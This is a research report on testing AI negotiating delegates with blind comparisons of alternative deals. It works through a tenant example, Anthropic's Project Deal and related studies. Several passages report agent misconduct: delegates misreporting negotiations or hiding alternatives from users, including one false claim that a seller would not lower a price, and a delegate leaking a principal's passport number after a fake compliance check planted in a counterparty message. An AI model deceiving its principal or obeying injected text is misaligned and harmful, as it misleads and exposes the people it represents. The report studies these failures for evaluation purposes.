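# Blind comparison of alternative deals as a test of whether people endorse what an AI delegate negotiated for them

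## What a blind comparison of deals is and why it is used

A blind comparison of deals tests whether a person endorses an agreement that an AI agent negotiated for them. The person sees the agreement next to others the agent could have reached, with nothing to show where each came from, and says which they prefer. The method is useful when the person's instructions were too vague or incomplete for anyone to tell from them alone whether the agent did what the person wanted.

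In this report, the agent is the AI delegate, and the principal is the person it bargains for and whom the deal binds. The counterparty is the other side in the negotiation, which may be a person, a firm or another AI agent. The no-deal option is what the principal would have if the talks failed. Endorsement is the principal's considered acceptance of a deal as one made on their behalf. It requires more than preferring that deal to the others shown, since the best of a poor set may still be something the principal would never have authorised.

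In a hypothetical case, a tenant asks an AI delegate to find a lease for "under $2,000 a month if possible, from about 1 June". The delegate negotiates a 24-month lease at $1,950. The landlord would also have signed any of three other leases, and without a new lease the tenant would stay in their present flat.

| | Monthly rent | Length | Start | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate's deal | $1,950 | 24 months | 1 June | None |
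| Alternative A | $2,050 | 12 months | 1 June | None |
| Alternative B | $1,900 | 24 months | 15 July | None |
| Alternative C | $1,990 | 18 months | 1 June | After 12 months |
| No-deal option | $2,100 | Month to month | Already there | Any month |

The delegate's deal meets every instruction the tenant gave. But "if possible" doesn't specify how far above $2,000 the tenant would go, "about" doesn't specify how far the date could move, and the tenant never mentioned the length of the lease. A two-year lease that they can't end early may suit them, or it may be the one term they would have refused.

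### Scoring against preferences written in advance

Researchers who build tests for negotiating agents mostly avoid this difficulty by writing the preferences down first. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, describe SocialRL, a method for training a small language model to bargain on someone's behalf in six simulated settings. In one of them, Marketplace, the model buys an item from a seller. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept rather than walk away. The buyer's score for a deal is

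score = (buyer's reservation price − agreed price) ÷ (buyer's reservation price − seller's reservation price)

The denominator is the range of prices at which a deal is possible, and the numerator is the part of that range that the buyer kept. A price at the seller's limit scores 1. A price at or above the buyer's limit scores 0, as does a negotiation that ends without agreement.

To score the leases this way, suppose the landlord would accept no less than $1,850 and the tenant would pay no more than their current rent of $2,100. The range is then $250. The delegate's deal scores 150 ÷ 250, or 0.6, which is fairly good. Alternative B scores higher, at 0.8, while C and A score lower, at 0.44 and 0.2.

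The arithmetic depends on two figures, and nobody in a real negotiation is likely to have both. The landlord has good reason to keep the $1,850 secret. The tenant may never have settled on a limit, and any limit they have probably changes with the other terms. For example, $2,100 for a flat they can leave next month is a different bargain from $2,100 for one they must keep for two years. The formula also scores both a bad deal and no deal as zero, even though staying put is acceptable to this tenant and signing a lease above their limit is not.

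A formula can cover more than price, but it then needs a longer list of values. In SocialRL's Job Interview setting, a worker and a recruiter bargain over salary, weekly holiday, position, workplace and company. The experimenters can score each of the roughly 10,000 possible contracts because they have assigned both sides a value for every option and a weight for every issue. In the Calendar setting, the delegate receives its principal's value for each candidate time slot, and the score measures where the chosen slot falls between the worst and best slots that both diaries allow. A formula for the tenant's deal would need figures for how much each month of commitment costs them and how much an exit clause is worth, and few tenants could supply either.

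Where the list exists, this kind of scoring works well. It provides a training signal, as when Hua and colleagues trained a small model and raised its Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.838. It can also expose failures that don't show in the signed terms. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 scenarios such as refund disputes, medical bills and second-hand sales, and judges the delegate by the duties that agency law places on human agents. The delegate receives a written mandate with two thresholds. It may accept an offer above the upper threshold on its own, must ask the principal before accepting one between the two, and must never accept one below the lower threshold. A simulated principal answers the delegate's questions by fixed rules and, in 30% of the scenarios, raises the lower threshold partway through. The headline measure, faithful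 success, requires the right outcome (which is sometimes no agreement) and no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

Seventeen openly downloadable models scored between 6% and 75% on that measure. A simple rule-based agent written with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built reached 92%, so the tasks were solvable. Of the models' 13,755 agreements, 48% involved at least one breach. In one episode, a model gave away the principal's passport number and home address because the counterparty's message contained a fake compliance check. A tenant would not learn of that disclosure from the term sheets, which is a good reason to keep checks for breaches alongside a blind comparison.

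But checking a deal against the person's instructions can only catch problems that the instructions cover. The tenant's instructions did not mention the length of the lease, so the lease the delegate negotiated would have passed such a check.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much agents knew about their principals in a market where they traded books for employees. Each participant chatted with the AI model Claude for five minutes about their reading, and separately ranked ten books. The ranking that the agent inferred from the chat agreed with the participant's own on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. This is surprisingly good for so short a conversation, as Anthropic says, but the agent still got about two pairs in five the wrong way round. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they served.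 The result may not carry over to leases, since a tenant might be more forthcoming about a home than about a summer read, but the tenant in the example gave the delegate only one sentence.

Even a full written description of a user's preferences may be a poor substitute for consulting the user. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations in which an agent either had its user's preferences as text or had to consult a user with the same preferences. Another language model played the user. The agents with a user to consult won payouts 13.7% higher on average, but they also behaved worse, as described below. A delegate's score in a test without a user may therefore poorly predict how it acts for a user it can consult.

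### Why "are you satisfied?" is a weak question

Asking principals whether they are satisfied with a deal requires no formula or reservation prices, but it does not show whether they would have preferred a deal they never saw. A tenant who wanted to pay under $2,000 a month and is paying $1,950 will very likely say yes. But they have seen only one lease and do not know that they could have had the right to leave after 12 months for another $40 a month, so their answer cannot reflect whether they would have preferred that option.

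People also know who made the deal, and their views about that are separate from their views about the terms. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each player had a private value for each colour and could gain only through swaps that another player accepted. Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different kind of AI help. The Advisor suggested a move, which the player could edit or discard. The Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. The same language model powered all three, and players could choose to act without it on any turn.

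When asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% of players chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none. But groups earned more with access to the Delegate than with access to the Advisor. On a scale where 1 is the largest total gain the chips allowed, groups without AI had averaged 0.537 in an earlier study. Access to the Delegate added 0.084 to that, and access to the Advisor added 0.006. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how players handled good suggestions: with the Advisor, they often bypassed the AI, and when they edited its offers, they more often shrank the trade than enlarged it.

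The evidence on earnings is shaky. The Delegate's effect on groups had a p-value of 0.033, which rose to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help. For individual players the gain was smaller (0.028) and was not significant even before correction. The model also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left Advisor users less time to think. The evidence on preferences is much firmer, and the players' reasons explain those preferences. Many who chose the Advisor wrote about trust and control, while those who chose the Delegate liked being spared the effort.

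Both attitudes could affect a satisfaction score. A tenant who resents having handed over the decision may rate a good lease too low, and one who is relieved not to have haggled may rate a mediocre one too high. This goes somewhat beyond what the experiment tested, since the players were choosing a kind of help for a future game and did not see rival deals. Zhu and colleagues point out that keeping control can be quite rational for someone who will have to answer for the outcome, but wanting control is not a judgment about the lease.

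The delegate's account can also mislead the principal, who usually has no other source for what happened in the negotiation. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, simulated users could talk to their agent but could not see the messages it exchanged with the other agent. In about 13% of the runs with a user, the agent misreported the negotiation or left out an important alternative. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one such run, the agent pressed the user to accept by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, which the seller had never said.

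Real principals might question their agents more or less closely than simulated ones do, so the 13% should not be read as a forecast. The correlation between misreporting and the payout matters more here. It was almost zero (0.03), so a good price is no sign that the delegate's report was true. If the delegate leaves an alternative out of its report, a tenant who is satisfied with the deal has no way to notice the omission.

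### The procedure in six steps

A blind comparison is meant to remove all of these influences at once. The tenant sees several leases without knowing which one the delegate agreed and without having read its report. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for negotiated deals. The closest published trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which employees ranked the results of four parallel markets without knowing which one was real. Much of the other evidence has to come from experiments on related questions.

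1. Produce the alternative deals. They should be ones that the counterparty could plausibly have accepted, and the no-deal option belongs beside them.
2. Hide the source of each deal, that is, whoever or whatever produced it: the delegate, another model, a human negotiator or a calculation. Each deal goes on a term sheet, a plain list of its terms in the same layout as all the others, and the delegate's report stays out.
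3. Word the question, so that the principal knows whether they are picking a favourite, accepting or refusing each deal, or both.
4. Choose the moment. The principal can compare before the deal binds them, just after, or once they have lived with it for a while.
5. Analyse the answers. With many comparisons this usually means a win rate, the share of comparisons in which principals prefer one source's deal to another's.
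6. Interpret the result, and in particular decide how far a preference among these deals amounts to endorsement of one of them.

Suppose the tenant goes through this and picks C. They have turned down a lease that is $40 a month cheaper and starts on the same date, in return for only a shorter term and the right to leave after a year. Their choice reveals a wish for flexibility that the instructions left out, and shows that it is worth at least roughly $480 to them over the first 12 months. The price formula ranked C below the delegate's deal and could not have revealed this preference, because it did not include flexibility.

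The delegate was asked for a low rent and an early June start and got both, so the tenant's choice does not show that it bargained badly. It lacked a fact about the tenant that one more question at the outset might have brought out. A single choice also cannot show whether the shorter term or the exit clause mattered to the tenant, because C has both. If the tenant had picked the delegate's lease, that would have been some evidence in its favour, though the tenant could prefer it to the other three without endorsing it.

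## Anthropic's Project Deal: ranking the results of four parallel markets

In Project Deal, Anthropic ran something close to the tenant's hypothetical comparison. For a week in December 2025, AI delegates bought and sold belongings for employees at the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic mainly wanted to learn whether delegates could run a market and whether a stronger model would get better terms. The blind ranking was one question in a survey at the end, and its result is harder to interpret than most accounts of the experiment suggest.

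### Four markets from the same instructions

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they had in mind and how their delegate should behave. Anthropic turned each interview into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before it starts work. Some of these instructions were about money, such as Brian's request for hard bargaining and low opening bids. But Mark wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" by his coworkers, and Rowan wanted a delegate that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

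Everyone had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100 plus what their delegate had earned from sales, minus what it had spent.

The delegates traded on Slack. They took turns in random order, and could use a turn to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary prose with no set protocol. Once trading began, participants could not intervene, and the delegates never asked them for advice or approval. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

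Anthropic ran this market four times at once, with the same people, belongings and instructions each time.

| Run | Model behind the delegates | Visible on Slack | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone | No | No |

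Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's frontier model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. In each of the mixed runs, B and C, a participant had an even chance of getting either model. The assignments were independent, so about half the participants should have had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other. These participants provide the cleanest evidence, because their belongings and instructions stayed the same while the model changed.

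In run A, the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The four runs together produced 782 deals, with a median price of $12.00 and a mean of $20.05. A counterparty's delegate had agreed to each deal, so participants were not comparing their deals with offers that nobody would have accepted.

### What the participants knew

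After the trading, Anthropic showed each participant the results of all four runs and asked them to rank the bundles from best to worst. A bundle was everything their delegate had bought and sold in one run. Participants also rated their satisfaction with individual deals and with each bundle, and how fair the deals were. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and reached the ranking question, but only 52 finished. Anthropic then revealed that run A was the real one, and people met to hand over the goods.

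Until that point, participants did not know which run was real or how the runs differed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that they also did not know which model had represented them. Hiding the real run kept participants from talking themselves into liking the bundle they were about to receive.

But the blinding was imperfect. Runs A and B were visible on Slack all week, so participants could follow the haggling and might have recognised those bundles in the survey. They could also have guessed that one of these two runs was the real one. And since they worked for the company that makes both models, some may have been able to tell Haiku's prose from Opus's. For anyone who had a different model in each mixed run, only one of the two bundles came from a market they could have watched. This difference adds noise to a small sample, though random assignment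 should stop it from favouring either model on average.

Every bundle also came from the participant's own delegate, working from the same interview, so the ranking could compare one model or week of trading with another, but not a delegate's deals with those the participant would have made in person. Anthropic does not mention including a no-deal option, in which participants would have kept their belongings and the full $100, so a participant may have ranked a bundle first without endorsing it. The ranking also had no effect on what anyone took home. A later section discusses ways to give such answers real consequences.

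### Better terms, similar judgments

Opus got its principals better terms than Haiku did, but their opinions of the results differed much less.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
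| Which bundle people ranked higher | Opus 17, Haiku 11 | 0.345 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.217 points higher | 0.378 |
| Fairness of a deal (1 to 7) | 4.05 against 4.06 | Not significant |

To estimate the difference in the number of deals, Anthropic compared each person's deal count between the two mixed runs. To estimate the difference in prices, it used all 782 deals and compared prices for the same item across runs, which was possible because 161 items sold in at least two runs. As a narrower check, it looked only at the 44 items that sold through an Opus delegate in one mixed run and a Haiku delegate in the other. These items sold for $3.64 more on average through Opus (p = 0.011).

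Individual sales show how the gap could arise. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and accepted $35 after a buyer haggled. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

A blog post by dgallitelli, drawing on the study's technical appendix, gives the average price for each pairing of models. Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. Haiku sellers got $19.69 from Haiku buyers and $18.84 from Opus buyers. On these figures, nearly all of the gap comes from Opus selling to Haiku. But each pairing covers a different mix of items, so these averages are weaker evidence than the comparisons of prices for the same item.

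Anthropic notes that even those comparisons may overstate how much better Opus bargained. It assigned the models at random but not the trades, and Opus may have been better at finding promising buyers and sellers. Opus's advantage may also depend on the kind of market. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), a critical survey of the company's commerce experiments, contrasts Project Deal with Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulation in which consumers' agents choose among merchants. When the number of merchants rose from 3 to 100, consumers lost 65.4% of their welfare with Claude Sonnet 4 but only 4.3% with the older GPT-4o. So a stronger model may bargain well one-to-one but choose badly from a long list.

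Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked their Haiku bundle higher. If people had no preference between the models, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in three (p = 0.345).

### Did people fail to notice?

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and did not seem to notice. It finds this uncomfortable because people with worse agents in real markets may not realise they are losing out. It also cautions that the experiment was not designed to examine this question closely. Others omit this caveat. The Decoder adds "the losers don't even notice" to the headline of *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, and dgallitelli concludes that satisfaction surveys will not detect this kind of inequality.

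Participants ranked the bundles with all four results in front of them. If the survey listed the prices, as the questions about fairness suggest it did, someone whose bike sold for $38 through one model could see that another model had got $65. The worry makes sense for someone who sees only the $38 deal, because they have no reason to suspect that another model would have done better. Not knowing what another delegate could have achieved may explain why satisfaction scores were similar, but it does not easily explain why 11 people preferred the bundle that Haiku had negotiated.

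The fairness scores are weak evidence of whether people noticed a disadvantage. The scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, and the averages for both models fell almost exactly in the middle. But a seller can get a fair price that is still lower than a better negotiator would have got. Both $38 and $65 might be fair for a broken bike whose owner had asked for $75 in another run. The averages could also hide a real difference. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, an Opus delegate that sold high and bought low would have pushed the ratings in opposite directions, and the effects would have cancelled out.

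#### Too few people

The sample may have been too small to detect a preference. Seventeen out of 28 (61%) preferred Opus, but at least 20 would have had to for the test to reach the usual 5% threshold. A later section covers how large a preference a sample this size could miss.

The satisfaction scores are also too imprecise to show that people were equally satisfied with Haiku's and Opus's deals. The p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.3 to +0.7 around the difference of 0.217 points. That range is consistent with a slight preference for Haiku's deals, no preference, or a preference for Opus's deals large enough to matter on a seven-point scale. The eight participants who never opened the survey and the nine who left before the end may also have felt differently from the rest.

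#### Bundles that differed in more than price

The four bundles differed in their contents as well as their prices. A delegate might buy a snowboard in one run and some books in another, and sell the bike in one run but not in the next. Participants averaged between five and six deals per run. The better model's prices were worth roughly $2.50 a deal, or about $14 over a whole bundle, and a single good or bad purchase could easily matter more than that.

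The delegates made some bad purchases. In the real run, where every delegate used Opus, one bought its principal the same model of snowboard they already owned. Anthropic was struck by how accurately the delegate had modelled the person's taste, but the person had no use for a second one. The delegates' knowledge of each person came only from a short interview, and the book trades in Project Swap showed that a short chat leaves much out. The two extra deals that Opus made per person are hard to value for the same reason. They benefit someone clearing out a closet, but perhaps not someone who ends up with two more things they didn't want.

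The more the bundles varied for reasons unrelated to the model, the more people Anthropic would have needed to detect the model's effect. This variation and the small sample could together account for the ranking, even if every participant had looked carefully at the prices.

#### People who wanted something other than a good price

Some participants may not have seen a lower price as a loss. Mark wanted to help coworkers take up hobbies, and selling cheaply would have helped him do that. Another employee's delegate offered a free day with her dog. Mikaela told her delegate to buy itself a gift, and it bought the ping-pong balls for $3. The money was also partly a gift from the company, and the event sounds enjoyable.

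This differs from the argument about varied bundles. A participant who mainly wanted a bike would still rather pay less for it. Mark might be content with the lower price even when everything else was the same. But not everyone can have been like him, since about 41% of participants asked for aggressive bargaining, according to dgallitelli. A worse price probably counted as a worse result for at least those people.

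### Data that would separate the explanations

Some of the necessary data should already exist. Every delegate in runs A and D used Opus, so any difference between a participant's bundles from those two runs came from how the trading went. Anthropic could check whether people rated those bundles as far apart as they rated their Opus and Haiku bundles from the mixed runs. If they did, chance differences in what was traded were large enough to hide the effect of the model. If they rated the A and D bundles almost alike, that explanation would be much weaker. The comparison is well matched because each pair of bundles includes one from a run that was visible on Slack and one from a run that was not.

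Outsiders cannot check this. According to dgallitelli, Anthropic has not released the data and did not preregister its analysis plan. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* adds that the company has a commercial interest in showing that its stronger model is worth paying for. That is a reason to want independent analysis of the price gap in particular, since it serves that interest much more than the weak preference for Opus in the ranking does.

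Other tests would need new questions. To find out whether people notice a poor deal, a researcher could show them a single deal and ask whether another negotiator would have done better. If people with Haiku gave the same answers as people with Opus, that would directly support Anthropic's conclusion. The researcher could also show sellers the same item at two prices, such as the bike at $38 and at $65, with the buyer and everything else unchanged. If sellers nearly always chose $65, that would show that they cared about price and that something else in the bundles had outweighed it. Sellers like Mark might choose $38 or say that they didn't mind.

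The 44 items that sold through both models would have suited this second test well. Comparing the rankings of people who asked for aggressive bargaining with everyone else's would also help, but 41% of 28 is only 11 or 12 people. If Anthropic had given every participant Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, instead of assigning models at random in each, all 61 people who reached the ranking question could have contributed to the comparison.

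Knowing what each item was worth to each participant would also help a researcher distinguish a bad price from a bad purchase. The delegates should probably not see those values. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of information in markets of AI agents that starts from Project Deal, argues that exact values can help agents find better trades but can also lead them to make demands that shift the gains to one side or prevent agreement. Collecting the values separately from the interview would keep them from affecting the negotiations that participants judge.

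Anthropic took a step in this direction with Project Swap, which it describes as a more controlled sequel. Project Swap used participants' separate rankings of the books to measure what they wanted. Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

That agrees with Project Deal, where asking for aggressive bargaining made no significant difference to how often items sold or what buyers paid. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but Anthropic attributed almost all of that to their starting prices, which were about $26 higher. The sequel therefore strengthens the evidence that the choice of model affects the terms a principal gets. There appears to be no published replication of the blind ranking. A list of favourite books cannot replace one,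 because it records what people wanted before trading rather than how they judge the finished deals.

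## How to produce the alternative deals

The evaluator, who runs the blind comparison, chooses the alternatives to the delegate's deal. That choice can determine the result before the principal reads any term sheets. Project Deal already had alternatives because Anthropic had run the same market four times. Most evaluators will start with one deal and have to produce the others.

### What makes an alternative fair

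Suppose the evaluator adds another lease to the tenant's list, at $1,500 a month with the right to leave at any time. The tenant will pick it, as almost anyone would. But the landlord in the example would accept no less than $1,850, so no delegate could have negotiated this lease, and the tenant's choice would make even a good delegate look bad.

An alternative can also be too weak. Suppose the delegate negotiated a poor lease, at $2,080 for 24 months, and the evaluator showed it beside two alternatives, one at $2,090 for 30 months and one at $2,095 for 36. The landlord would gladly sign either alternative. The tenant would probably rank the delegate's lease first, and the delegate would get credit for beating two leases that nobody had tried to improve.

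An alternative deal must be one the counterparty would have accepted. It should also be comparable in scope, which for the tenant means covering the same flat and settling the same questions. If one lease includes a parking space and the others don't mention parking, the tenant may choose based on parking alone, or may assume that every lease includes a space.

The third requirement is that the evaluator state a rule for producing the alternatives before knowing the delegate's result. One such rule is "Run the delegate three more times and show all three leases." An evaluator who chooses from 20 candidates after seeing the delegate's $1,950 lease can make the delegate look good or bad, perhaps without meaning to. The rule should also specify the effort put into each alternative, because the best of ten attempts is much harder to beat than a single attempt.

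Alternatives can come from several sources, and each makes the comparison a test of something different.

| Source of the alternative | What the comparison measures | Cost | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same delegate, run again | Luck | Low if the counterparty is simulated | Repeats the delegate's blind spots |
| Another model | Skill | Low if the counterparty is simulated | Result depends on the counterparty's model |
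| Human negotiator | AI against a hired person | A fee and several days | Counterparties may treat AI worse |
| The principal | What delegating gained or lost | The principal's own time | The principal recognises the deal |
| One term changed | Which term matters | Low | Stays close to the delegate's deal |
| Calculation | Joint gains the deal missed | Both sides' values for every term | Those values are rarely available |
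| Mediator, after signing | Room for improvement | Time and consent from both sides | Only has to improve on the delegate's deal |

### The same delegate, or another model

To rerun the delegate, the evaluator gives it the same instructions and lets it negotiate again from the start. Language models generate text partly at random, so the second negotiation will go differently, and the rent may come out at $1,930 or $1,990. If the tenant strongly prefers some of these leases to others, luck matters a lot, and a single deal is poor evidence about the delegate.

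But a delegate that didn't raise early exit in one negotiation will probably not raise it in the next. The tenant would then see several two-year leases at slightly different rents, and their choice wouldn't show that they wanted flexibility. The evaluator should also use the same temperature, the setting that controls the model's randomness, as in the real negotiation. At a temperature of zero, the reruns may be almost identical, which would make luck seem unimportant.

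Replacing the delegate with a different model should show how much skill matters, but the deals can also differ for other reasons. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. The buyer had private information about demand, and the two sides bargained over quantity and payment. When models from the same company played both sides, the buyer kept on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the companies' best models faced each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Qwen's best model, though highly capable, was the weakest seller against the other companies' models, keeping only 27% of the gains.

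A second model may win the tenant a better lease because it does well against the particular model the landlord uses. Against a different landlord's model, the first could get the better lease. The evaluator can try several models on the landlord's side, or limit the conclusion to the landlord's model they tested.

Both models also need the same instructions. Liang and Xu told each model how much delay would cost, and those costs accounted for about 90% of the variation their design could explain in the split. If the evaluator instructs the second model differently, the comparison may reflect the difference in instructions more than the difference between the models.

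They also found that the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A landlord would not knowingly accept a money-losing lease that their agent had signed, so an agent's agreement is good evidence that a deal was reachable only if the agent was competent.

### A human negotiator

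Many people who ask whether a delegate did well want to know whether a person would have done better. Hiring a person costs money and takes longer, and the result may differ in style as well as quality. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people played a chip-trading game much like the one in *Choose Your Agent*, and language models then played from the same starting positions. With three colours of chip, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and the better groups of models achieved 62%. The models made cautious offers that other models usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer but were rejected more often. The models date from 2024, so the percentages may be out of date, but two sources can still achieve similar gains through quite different offers.

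A human negotiator may also get a better deal simply because the other side treats humans better. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested this with 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three had 12 points to divide in each of ten rounds. Any two players could settle the split, even if the third got nothing. The points lost value every second and were worthless after two minutes. Players could make and accept proposals only by choosing squares on a grid. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human, and none knew their own label.

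In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round and players labelled human earned £0.879, a difference of about 18%. The AI-labelled players joined slightly fewer agreements, but about 71% of the gap came from smaller payoffs in the agreements they did join. The gap was visible from the first offers. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent with each label offered 3.33 points to the one labelled human and 2.39 to the one labelled AI. The gap showed little sign of narrowing over the ten rounds.

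In about half the groups, the instructions described the AI players as delegates for people who had handed over their decisions, which is closest to the tenant's situation. This description made little difference. The gap was £0.148 a round with it and £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as acting independently, although the experiment could not quite rule out a modest effect of the wording.

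A tenant's AI delegate wouldn't necessarily do exactly 18% worse, because a lease negotiation is very different from this game. The landlord usually deals with one tenant at a time, has no two-minute limit and can discuss reasons. But the experiment shows that a label alone can affect the terms people get. If the landlord makes the human negotiator a better opening offer, the human's lease may win the blind comparison even though the delegate bargained just as well.

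Whether the evaluator should remove the effect of a landlord's dislike of AI depends on what they want to know. A tenant deciding whether to use an AI delegate again should leave it in, because that dislike would cost them money. A developer who wants to know how well the model bargains should take it out, for example by having both negotiators write to the landlord under the same neutral description, such as "the tenant's representative".

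### The principal's own negotiation

If the tenant also negotiates a lease themselves, the comparison shows most directly what they gained or lost by delegating. But they must then make the effort they had hoped to save, and they will recognise their own lease at once.

Negotiating may also change what the tenant wants. Kersten and Mallory (1998), in *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation*, argue that some aims become relevant only during bargaining. They describe a compassionate negotiator who doesn't mention compassion when an analyst asks about her aims, but makes concessions because of it once she is dealing with the other side. A tenant who has spent an afternoon negotiating with the landlord may likewise start to care about something that would not have mattered if the delegate had done all the talking, and might then judge every lease differently. It therefore seems best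 for the tenant to rank the other leases before negotiating, and for the evaluator to report the tenant's own lease separately as an unblinded result.

### Changing one term at a time

Two variations on the delegate's lease could show whether the tenant chose Alternative C for its shorter term or for its exit clause.

| | Monthly rent | Length | Start | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate's deal | $1,950 | 24 months | 1 June | None |
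| Shorter lease | $1,970 | 18 months | 1 June | None |
| Exit clause | $1,975 | 24 months | 1 June | After 12 months |

If the tenant prefers the third lease to the first but not the second, the exit clause made the difference. The rents differ because the landlord would want something in return for the concession. At $1,950, the lease with the exit clause would be at least as good for the tenant in every respect, so choosing it would reveal very little, and the landlord might well have refused it.

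It is hard to find out what the landlord would charge for each change. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School describes a technique that could help, in which a negotiator makes several offers at once without signalling a preference for any of them. The delegate could put all three leases to the landlord during the real negotiation and record which ones the landlord would sign. This would take little extra effort, and the alternatives would be deals the tenant could have had.

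However, this method can't reveal that the delegate pursued the wrong kind of deal. If the tenant would have been happiest with a six-month lease that included the bills, they won't discover that from small changes to a two-year lease.

### Computed deals and later improvements

A deal is efficient if no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other. When both sides' values are known, a computer can find such a deal. For their chip game, Qian and colleagues calculated the allocation that maximises

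total value = Σ (value of a chip to a player × number of those chips the player holds)

where the sum covers every player and every colour. The number of chips of each colour has to stay the same, no player can hold fewer than zero of any colour, and no player can end up worse off than at the start.

For a lease, the evaluator would need the same figures for this calculation as for a scoring formula, but for the landlord as well as the tenant. The calculation would not determine how to share the gains, since equally efficient leases can favour either side, so the evaluator would need another rule for choosing among them.

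Even with a fair split, the computed lease is a demanding standard. The landlord would sign it, unlike the $1,500 lease, but the delegate may have had no way to find it. Qian and colleagues note that when the parties' values are private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee an efficient result and also give everyone a reason to be truthful. The best players in their experiment, programs written specifically for the game, reached only 74% to 80% of the maximum. So the computed lease can show how much the two sides missed, but a delegate that falls short of it may still have bargained well.

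Another way to improve a deal is to revisit it after both sides have agreed. Raiffa (1985) named this idea in *Post-settlement settlements*. Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* that the parties pause before carrying out their agreement and ask whether they can improve it. A mediator can help, and the original deal stands unless both parties prefer the new one.

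Many people decline the chance to improve a deal they have already reached. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) studied INSPIRE, an online system on which pairs of people negotiated on behalf of a bicycle maker and a parts supplier. They had to agree on price, delivery, payment and returns, with 180 possible packages. The system had already calculated how much each person valued the options. Of the 528 people who reached agreement, 318 had settled on an inefficient package. INSPIRE showed them up to five efficient ones, each at least as good for both sides by their own stated values, and invited them to keep negotiating. Only 66 people (20.8%) did so, and 39.4% of those still didn't choose an efficient package.

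The people who declined INSPIRE's invitation don't seem to have ignored the system's scores, since 65% of them had called the scores very or extremely useful. Kersten and Mallory point out that a package is efficient only with respect to the issues in the model, so someone who also cares about fairness may reasonably refuse a package that scores higher. They add that participants may distrust a computer's suggestion or want to finish. Accepting the invitation also meant reopening the negotiation, so many refusals may have had little to do with the new terms. If people still preferred their original packages in a blind comparison with no further bargaining, that would be much better evidence that the calculation had left something out.

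A mediator's improvement has a different fault as a test of the delegate. The mediator starts from the delegate's deal and has to find one that both sides prefer, so whenever the mediator succeeds, the delegate's deal will almost certainly lose the comparison. The mediator may also have had better information. *Countering Negotiation Power Asymmetries by Using the Adjusted Winner Algorithm* (2023) says that a prominent source of inefficiency is negotiators' efforts to hide their real preferences and costs. It proposes improving a first agreement with Adjusted Winner, a procedure in which each side distributes points among the issues to show how much it cares about each. For example, a landlord may tell a mediator in confidence that the flat is hard to let in winter, but may have had good reason not to tell the tenant's delegate. Evaluators should therefore report comparisons with a mediator's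 improvement separately from those with reruns or other models.

### Keeping the counterparty the same

To compare two negotiators fairly, the evaluator needs a counterparty that behaves the same way towards both. A real landlord probably won't, because by the third negotiation they have learned what tenants ask for, and they may be tired of the subject or have another applicant. A simulated counterparty avoids this problem.

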